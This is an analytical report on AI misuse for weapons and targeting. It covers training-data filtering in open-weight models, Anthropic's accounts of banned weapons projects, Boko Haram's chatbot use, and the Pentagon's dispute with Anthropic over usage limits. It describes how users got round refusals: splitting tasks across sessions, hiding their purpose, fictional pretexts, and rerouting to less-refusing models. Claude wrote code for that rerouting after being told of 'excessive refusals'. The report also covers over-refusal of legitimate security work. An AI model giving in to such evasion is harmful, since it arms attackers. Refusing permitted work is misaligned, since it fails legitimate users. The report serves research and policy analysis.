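Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did not noticeably reduce the models' ability in other subjects. The models remained resistant to relearning the material even after the researchers retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed.

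Although the filtered models lacked knowledge of dangerous biology, they did well on questions about it when given a scientific passage that contained the answer. A further defence reduced this ability, but no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood both retraining and supplied passages.

Filtering training data is a poor safeguard against targeting, though it is promising against biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably argue that in biology, a person who can find the right passage to give a model may not need the model much. In targeting, the user always supplies the photograph or the posts, and the model interprets them with general knowledge that a developer could hardly leave out. The engineering behind a drone's flight software is also hard to leave out, though less so, because civilian drones need it too.

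Filtering has a mixed record even in other fields. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering could also leave a model too "naive" to notice when someone was using it maliciously.

The most encouraging recent result came in November 2026, when Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model at regular intervals to become worse at predicting some of the removed text. An attacker would then need 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a model with about 1 billion parameters back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from about three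 times in the smallest model to about twenty times in the largest.

An attacker needed roughly twenty books of text instead of roughly one, which was still only about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. In a longer attack on medical questions, the method also no longer outperformed filtering that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Leading open-weight models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the one Glarou and Jaggi tested. The protection might become substantial if the trend continued at that scale, but nobody has tested this.

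*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) shows mathematically that removing every dangerous document from the training data does not determine how quickly a model can learn the subject later. The paper also reports rewriting the weights of the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* in an equivalent form that left its answers unchanged. In a retraining test, that model then learned more slowly than the filtered one. Slow learning in any such test therefore does not prove that the knowledge is missing, and an attacker who rewrites the weights in another equivalent form may progress faster than the test suggests.

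Results from biology are also mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering pretraining data reduces unwanted ability more in larger language models. It also cites a case involving Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, in which retraining on virus data that the developers had left out improved some potentially dangerous abilities.

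These defences are best seen as making an attack harder. Casper and colleagues note that retraining a model for thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable text could be harder. That might stop an impulsive teenager but would not stop an army, which is also likely to have better text on warfare than anything the developer removed.

### The case for open weights

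The benefits of open weights are large, and most do not depend on removing refusals. A small firm can keep sensitive data on its own machines and run a modest model without paying for each question. *Beyond the binary*, a paper by the European think tank CFG, cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. The paper notes that there is little direct evidence about open-weight models, so the estimate is only a loose guide to their value.

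Open-weight models also make their users less dependent on the developer. The developer of a closed model can raise the price, change the rules or stop serving a country, but someone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it. This is valuable to a government that does not want its hospitals or defence to depend on a foreign company, because few countries can afford to train a leading model themselves.

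Open weights have also made much of the safety research possible. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers study a model close to the leading closed ones. Researchers outside the developers needed access to weights to measure the safety gap and to test whether filtering survives retraining.

Some defenders need a model that does not refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that safety training led models to refuse legitimate work defending computer systems. Telling a model that the work was authorised did not reliably help and sometimes seemed to make refusals more likely. NPR reports that security researchers can use models with their refusals removed to help catch criminals, and that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. War crimes investigators could have similar trouble if a model refused to examine pictures of weapons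 and bodies.

The developer of a closed model could serve many of these people by checking who they are and relaxing the guardrails for them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar approach to knowledge, with a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for trusted users. But someone has to decide whom to trust, and a volunteer group or an investigator from an unfriendly country may not qualify.

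The maker of the removal program made a broader objection, telling NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". *Position* (2026) raises the related concern that a government could use data filtering and other safety methods to keep political information out of models. Both concerns are serious. Unlike most citizens, armed forces can negotiate for looser restrictions.

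The same model gives some users more power than others. A dissident using a model with its refusals removed gains a capable assistant, while the police looking for the dissident can run thousands of copies of the same model on seized messages.

The balance of benefits and risks also depends on the model. Publishing a model that can summarise records on a laptop brings most of the privacy and cost benefits with little added danger. Publishing one like Kimi K3 brings greater benefits to research and independence, but also lets an attacker do more. To judge how much more before release, a developer would have to test the model with its refusals removed and after hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of hostile retraining before release.

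## Weapons and targeting work found on commercial platforms

Misuse of a closed model is easier to detect because its operator can read users' conversations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of misuse of Claude that it had found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases involved conventional weapons, and in another a user gathered information for attacks on American warships. Unlike the tests by Vals AI and GAO, these cases show misuse by people with projects of their own, some of whom already had the hardware.

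Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse. They show what some users have tried, but not how often such attempts occur.

### American warships in public records

A user whom Anthropic links to Iran used Claude to help compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces. The material came from public sources and included ship and aircraft identifiers, a list of websites that revealed naval movements, and the names of American personnel taken from captions of military photographs. The user also had Claude collect published weaknesses in the kinds of equipment that ships carry.

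This work belonged mostly to the "find" step of the kill chain, with some of the "fix" step. It fits Anthropic's argument about the cost of analysts, since a navy can no longer assume that no one will read thousands of photo captions. But warships move, so a handbook is much less useful to an attacker than a ship's current position. If the user worked for the Iranian state, Claude probably saved its analysts time without giving them a new ability. Anthropic does not name the user's employer, but the same account also developed software for Iranian state systems, including part of a domestic surveillance platform.

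Anthropic mentions no refusals in the naval work. It banned the account and passed information to governments, but by then the user had handbooks. It is unknown whether anyone used them to plan an attack.

### A rocket that failed its test

A group in northern Yemen was working on three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which would manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic does not tie the group to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, but a group with three missile programmes is unlikely to be made up of amateurs.

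The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. One copy of Claude wrote guidance software, another did research and a third checked the first one's code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and divided the work among many sessions, and some got through.

The group eventually fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. A faulty motor or a loose wire can make a rocket fail as easily as faulty software can, and Anthropic had only a limited view of the rest of the programme, so the failure is weak evidence of the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. The long-range missile may have been little more than an ambition, because it would need engines and materials that no chatbot can supply.

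The group's quick return to Claude is more worrying than the failed launch. A team that can diagnose each failure the same day needs less time between tests, and may need fewer engineers. Claude's contribution is hard to judge because the group already had expertise with its hardware and might have found human programmers.

### A drone swarm designed to choose its own targets

In mid-May 2026, a team in Russia began using Claude Code to build a swarm of kamikaze drones. Claude wrote and tested software for coordinating the drones, steering them to a target and locating enemy drone operators. The design put a small language model on board. The system could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision, which would make the finished drone an autonomous weapon.

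Claude would not have been used during an attack. But the project weakens the assurance OpenAI draws from running its models only in data centres, because a model in a data centre can still help write the software for the model on the drone.

The team also trained an image-recognition program on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted into friendly and enemy equipment. This is close to Jaff and Ozerov's warning that someone could use a general-purpose model to label footage for a weapon. But Anthropic does not say that Claude did the labelling, so the case confirms that people want to build such systems without showing that they use chatbots to label the footage.

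The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic reports no flights or attacks. The company stopped the project by the end of August, so the team had used Claude for no more than about three and a half months. That is quick progress for a small group, if the software worked as intended.

Anthropic believes the group were freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a state organisation. They claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other Russian bodies. Anthropic could not verify this, and freelancers looking for contracts would have reason to exaggerate their funding. The group got around the ban on users in Russia by disguising its location. It used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, and Anthropic mentions no refusals on the ninth.

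### Air-defence targets in Taiwan

The fourth user was probably a defence researcher in China. Anthropic found links between the user and several institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Some of the academy's researchers had earlier adapted Meta's Llama for military questions. Claude helped the user design and build software to plan how to jam or otherwise suppress an enemy's air defences. The software estimated what each radar could detect, ranked sites by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming missions over several days. It went through 12 versions and grew to about 16 modules.

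Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases, missile batteries and a command bunker. This work is decision support for an attack on a specific place, and it covers target selection more fully than any other case.

Military researchers everywhere model wars that their governments may never fight, and Taiwan is the obvious example for a Chinese researcher, so a default scenario does not amount to a war plan. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the Chinese army adopted the software and whether the figures for Taiwan's radars were accurate. If those figures were rough public estimates, the rankings would be rough too, however well Claude had written the code.

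Safeguards flagged some of the content, which helped Anthropic identify the user, but the project still reached its twelfth version. The researcher had also connected the software to a model running on an internal network, so the software would still have had a model to use after a ban.

### How ordinary requests hide a programme

Most of the work in these projects would look ordinary on its own. A request to make a flying vehicle more stable could come from a crop-spraying company. In another of Anthropic's cases, a purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look up suppliers and draft requests for quotes, probably on behalf of government and defence customers. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane. Users also lie about who they are. One user drafting a torpedo-defence proposal for the Chinese navy claimed to be an American defence manufacturer.

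Refusal training works much better when users state a harmful purpose openly. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but its safeguards were less reliable once the user split the work into small tasks in separate sessions.

Giving the model a longer memory would not necessarily solve this. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a test by the security company Alice in which a model helped with every stage from acquiring dangerous biological materials to deploying them, all in a single 54-page session. The model had the whole conversation to work from, but each request followed reasonably from the last answer, and nothing marked the point where it should have stopped.

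Reviewing a whole account is more promising than reviewing single sessions. Suppose an automatic check flags 3% of a weapons team's sessions and 1% of an ordinary drone engineer's. A reviewer can infer almost nothing from one flag, but over 400 sessions the team would collect about 12 flags and the engineer about four. If flags occurred independently, investigating every account with eight or more would catch about 91% of such teams but also lead to investigations of about 5% of the engineers. Engineers vastly outnumber weapons teams, so most of the investigated accounts would still be innocent, and a person would have to read them.

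Such a review also needs records. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. This protects sensitive information, but it also prevents reviewers from finding patterns in those conversations. Anthropic found that a platform serving virologists had used this kind of service to hide what its customers were asking.

### What a ban leaves behind

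Closing an account prevents further requests from it, but the user keeps any code that Claude has already helped write. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, which ran it on its own premises with local models. Anthropic acknowledges that its ban had no effect on the system once it was in use.

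Users also return after being banned. The best example is the virology platform, which had been giving researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. After Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and was soon working under new identities. The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described the problem as excessive refusals.

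There is less evidence that weapons developers are moving to models they host themselves. The Chinese researcher was already running such a model alongside Claude, and Anthropic does not say whether the researcher moved the work to it after the ban. Switching to a self-hosted model would be an obvious next step for anyone who had lost an account.

How much capability a banned user would lose by switching to an open-weight model depends on the task. In Anthropic's own measurements, the best open-weight model was close behind closed models at locating people from their writing but far behind at guiding a drone. A ban should therefore hinder the rocket group more than the compiler of naval handbooks.

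### The classifiers for weapons and explosives

Anthropic responded to the weapons cases with new classifiers to detect and block requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. The classifiers can act during a conversation, whereas investigators may take months to find a project.

Safeguards are more likely to work for explosives than for weapons software, because few people outside mining and demolition need detailed help making powerful explosives. Weapons software is much harder to separate from other engineering. Software that steers a drone towards a moving vehicle has a lot in common with software that lands a delivery drone on a moving boat, and a classifier that relied on the word "missile" would miss any request that left it out.

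The classifiers also might not have covered all four projects. The naval handbooks involved no explosives or weapon design. The Taiwan software helped choose targets for jamming, which a classifier for weapons development might or might not catch, depending on how Anthropic defined that category.

Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that an imperfect classifier can still be useful. When one researcher was planning experiments on a dangerous strain of bird flu, classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help. In two other cases, the classifiers did little to stop researchers working on toxins, because the classifiers covered known biological weapons and the work could equally have led to medicines. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably determine a user's intent in such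 fields, and that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

The same reasoning applies to guidance software, but checking users would be a bigger task because far more people write software for drones than study dangerous viruses. Many drone programmers are students or hobbyists with no institution to vouch for them.

### What former Boko Haram members described

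*God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, by Cambridge University researcher Antonia Juelich, draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the paper in July 2026. Boko Haram's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's international network, and a group known as JAS.

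HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They asked for help with explosives, captured weapons and tactics, and reviewed attacks with the chatbots afterwards. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up to commanders or special units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts the size of these units at five to 20 people. Foreign operatives, some of them linked to the Islamic State, trained selected commanders and supplied laptops.

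The chatbots sometimes refused. Trained users then reworded the request, asked the foreign trainers for help or tried a different chatbot. The group had accounts with six companies, which limited the effect of any one company's refusal. Some users claimed to need the details for a film, according to ASIS International, much as Vals AI's researchers gave their tasks a fictional purpose.

Former members were enthusiastic about the results. One said that, after an attack in which 60 had died, AI taught the group to send 20 fighters in some cases where it might once have sent 200. Another credited AI with more powerful bombs. But the group could have learned to send fewer fighters from the deaths alone, and the bomb-making skills could have come from the foreign operatives, whose networks had long passed on weapons skills. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities,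 or claim that it had made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

ISWAP fighters' enthusiasm for AI could exceed its results. Members had seen motorcycles jump over obstacles in a film and used AI to learn how to cross army trenches that way. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former member says that after much practice they could do it. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

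Interviewers cannot entirely remove the weaknesses of such testimony. People who have left an armed group may exaggerate what they knew or play down what they did. Because so few members could use the tools, some of the 27 were probably repeating what others had told them, and several may have described the same training session. However, Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and had time to build trust. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported his own early findings, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

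The dates are also uncertain. France 24 puts the latest interviews in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner puts them in 2025 and 2026. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) gives mid-2025 as the date of the latest use that anyone described, which probably explains the discrepancy. Most of the evidence concerns 2023 and 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a good deal since then. GAO's results from spring 2026 suggest that the safeguards still could not stop a persistent user.

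The trainers' lessons in getting round safeguards may have mattered less than the laptops and accounts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a test of five platforms in which commands meant to defeat safeguards raised the share of useful answers only from 49% to 50%. It also finds limited evidence that AI has improved the outcomes of terrorist attacks. Obtaining materials remains an obstacle, though a much smaller one for Boko Haram, which already has fighters, weapons and territory, than for someone acting alone.

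Both factions assigned people to the work, and outside contacts helped them manage paid subscriptions. This suggests that commanders thought the chatbots were helpful, though it doesn't prove that they were. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and the interviews fit that forecast fairly well.

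### The drawbacks of relying on one company's records

Anthropic could read what users asked Claude but saw little of what they built, while Juelich heard what fighters had done but relied on their memory of what the chatbots had told them. Few sources record both the conversations and what people did with the answers. DW notes that security agencies often don't release details of how attackers used AI, although an expert told the British parliament that court filings increasingly include suspects' conversations with chatbots. Such filings are useful for studying lone attackers, but because a state's missile engineers seldom end up in court, filings are unlikely to reveal much about them.

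Other companies also publish information about misuse, but the examples Anthropic mentions concern different problems. Microsoft has described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi, and OpenAI and Google have written about attempts to copy their models' abilities. Much of the detailed public evidence about weapons work on commercial platforms therefore comes from Anthropic.

This skews the cases towards users Anthropic is looking for. All six weapons cases involved people in China, Russia or Yemen. The company bars users in China and Russia, so an engineer there breaks its rules by using Claude at all, and may attract attention that an engineer in a permitted country would not. The cases are not evidence that weapons developers elsewhere behave better. They also exclude anyone who avoided detection or gave up on Claude and used a competitor. When the virology platform began sending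 requests to other companies' models, only those companies could have seen the answers.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusions about who the users were because most of the conversations and account data remain private. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold them, since releasing them could help other weapons developers or expose innocent people. But the company competes with Chinese developers, which gives it an interest in the conclusions. Its account is more credible because it includes unflattering admissions, such as that its model had worked on 12 versions of a Chinese targeting program.

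Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes AI companies as becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies". They can now see weapons projects early, when governments and UN investigators would once have had to wait for wreckage. Wreckage has the advantage that several teams can examine it and disagree. It would also establish whether a weapon flew, but probably not whether a chatbot had written its software.

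## The Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions

A government can ask a developer to loosen its guardrails, whereas the users in Anthropic's misuse cases had to hide what they were doing. In early 2026 the US defence department (the Pentagon) demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, and the government blacklisted it. In the argument that followed, people often confused restrictions in a contract with restrictions in the model itself.

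### How the companies relaxed their own bans

OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned military use until January 2024, when the company deleted that wording but kept a ban on developing weapons. According to TechRadar, OpenAI employees revealed that the Pentagon had been using the company's models before this change through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and did not apply the same policies.

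Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies in November 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. It had made the promise after employees protested against its work on an early version of Maven.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. The news site The Intercept later sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The contracts also required them to forecast the risks of their future models, so the Pentagon was paying partly for their judgement about what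 those models might do wrong. In an excerpt published by the AI Now Institute, the contracts credit the companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft", a claim that Heidy Khlaaf called dubious.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had been a willing supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this history. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

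In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

Neither exception covered decision support, so the Pentagon could, without breaking the terms, have Claude propose targets for an officer to approve and use it in its targeting system during the Iran war. The disagreement was therefore narrower than it often seemed from the public argument.

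Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude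 without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation came on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

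### Two designations in two courts

A supply-chain designation lets the Pentagon bar a company from supplying the department's sensitive computer systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court had to review his use of each.

| | Section 3252, a procurement law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
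| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

The March injunction also suspended Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon therefore kept removing Claude from its systems even though Anthropic had won in California.

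In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing first. The Pentagon had initially warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access a deployed model or see the Pentagon's prompts. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could do the same with a software update, and that Anthropic differed from them only in its questions and public criticism.

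She also found that the reasoning came after the decision. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, although the law required the Pentagon to consider them.

The D.C. Circuit applied the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product even with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch. But the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one through training.

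Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, suggesting that the term "manipulation" covers deliberate deception, not a restriction that a contractor states openly, because the law lists it alongside acts such as sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

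The rulings interpret two differently worded laws, so both interpretations can be right, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views. That is difficult to accept in full, because Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But Lin was also judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond dropping a supplier. Perhaps the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic even if the company had stayed silent, but added the wider punishment because it had spoken out.

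By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again even if Anthropic won the case outright.

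### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work within hours of the move against Anthropic (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*). OpenAI listed three red lines for the use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

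OpenAI's first two red lines cover the same subjects as Anthropic's exceptions, so it seems odd that the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic. The wording probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies where law or department policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the restriction could weaken too, whereas Anthropic wanted exceptions that would hold whatever the policy said. An unnamed source in a Verge report, copied by TechYes, went further and said that all of OpenAI's terms amounted to "any lawful use". The source was familiar with the negotiations but may have had an interest in how the public saw them.

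Lawyers raised a similar problem with the red line on surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that the legality of large-scale analysis of Americans' data is unclear. A promise to follow the law may therefore permit much of what most people would call mass surveillance. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add protections, but they had not signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the agreement in early March.

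At that time OpenAI had published only short extracts of the contract (The Intercept, 2026), so outsiders could not check how the restrictions fitted with its other terms. Even the red line on automated decisions may not cover decision support, because an officer makes the final choice.

In contract records obtained by The Intercept, one version of an OpenAI contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that version was a draft. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it.

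Biddle's evidence gives some reason to doubt this. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both parties on 6 February, refers to a contract with the same version number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. But two drafts can share a version number, and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. The Pentagon evidently wanted the clause, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. It is unresolved whether OpenAI ever agreed to it.

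Less is known about Google and xAI. The Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model for GenAI.mil in December 2025, and Hegseth announced a month later that xAI's Grok would join it. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' contracts for classified networks.

### What changes when each restriction goes

Anthropic's two exceptions were contract clauses governing what the Pentagon could do with Claude. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Deleting both on 27 February would have left Claude's responses unchanged, but it would have given officers permission for uses that the contract had forbidden and removed Anthropic's grounds for objecting. Such clauses offer little protection against a customer willing to break them in secret, but they do influence a large department whose lawyers read contracts before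 approving a project.

A classifier or a deployment limit works whether or not the customer respects the contract. OpenAI says it kept its own classifiers running and would supply its models only through the cloud. If OpenAI removed the classifiers, its models would receive requests that are now blocked, and the company would lose one way of noticing a breach. The cloud limit would prevent the Pentagon from putting a model on a drone that has to work after losing its data link. Claude Gov had much weaker protection, because its monitor gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

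The model's refusals come from its training. Training it to refuse less changes its answers for every user of that version, even if the contract stays the same. A cautious model could refuse a task that the contract allowed, or a model that never refused would carry out one that the contract prohibited.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model to the agency's work. An "all lawful uses" clause would not have prevented the refusals, because the contract had not caused them.

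The request for "minimal refusal rates" was aimed at this third kind of restriction. There is a reasonable case for it, because military analysts routinely ask about weapons and a model trained for the public would probably refuse many legitimate requests. But a low refusal rate does not show which requests the model still refuses. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,990 are lawful and ten would help somebody commit a war crime. A model that wrongly refused 20 lawful requests and complied with all ten criminal ones would have a refusal rate of 0.2%. A model that made the same 20 mistakes but refused the criminal requests would look slightly worse by this measure, with a rate of 0.3%.

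A better contract would set a limit on wrongful refusals and separately list what the model must still refuse. Refusals can also protect against mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 usually ended Vals AI's drone survey once it saw the casualties, and a version trained to almost never refuse might well have continued.

### The case for leaving the limits to the government

The Pentagon argues that military decisions should be under democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but nobody elects the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. Amodei accepted the principle and wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a company violates that principle by setting conditions on a sale.

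A company that will not sell its product for one purpose usually does not set national policy, because the government remains free to pursue that purpose by other means. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company's terms would amount to national policy if only that company had an adequate model, or if every leading developer insisted on the same clause.

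The Pentagon also holds that the law already sets suitable limits, so suppliers don't need to add their own. But in classified work, the government's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, and courts seldom review their opinions. Permitting "all lawful uses" therefore gives the Pentagon most of the power to interpret its own limits. The same is true of rifles and trucks, whose makers don't normally restrict how an army uses them. Unlike a rifle maker, however, an AI supplier has to predict how its product will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

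A third premise is that a tool that refuses in combat is dangerous. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At the May hearing, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

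Unexpected refusals are a real risk, as the public health agency found. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which makes the risk a poor reason to exclude one company. A better response is to test each version for refusals, which the Pentagon already had the chance to do.

The danger of a refusal also depends on the model's job. If a model refuses to rank a list of targets, an analyst can rank them instead, provided the unit still has enough analysts. If a model controlling an autonomous weapon refuses, it could ruin an attack or leave soldiers undefended. Anthropic wanted to withhold Claude from that use, so respecting the exception would have kept Claude out of the setting where its refusals could do the most harm.

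The Pentagon's last premise is that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. According to Michael, the company said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. If so, the offer was unworkable, because the military cannot wait for a company's permission during a missile attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Press reports in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and the record contains no evidence that the company tried to stop the work.

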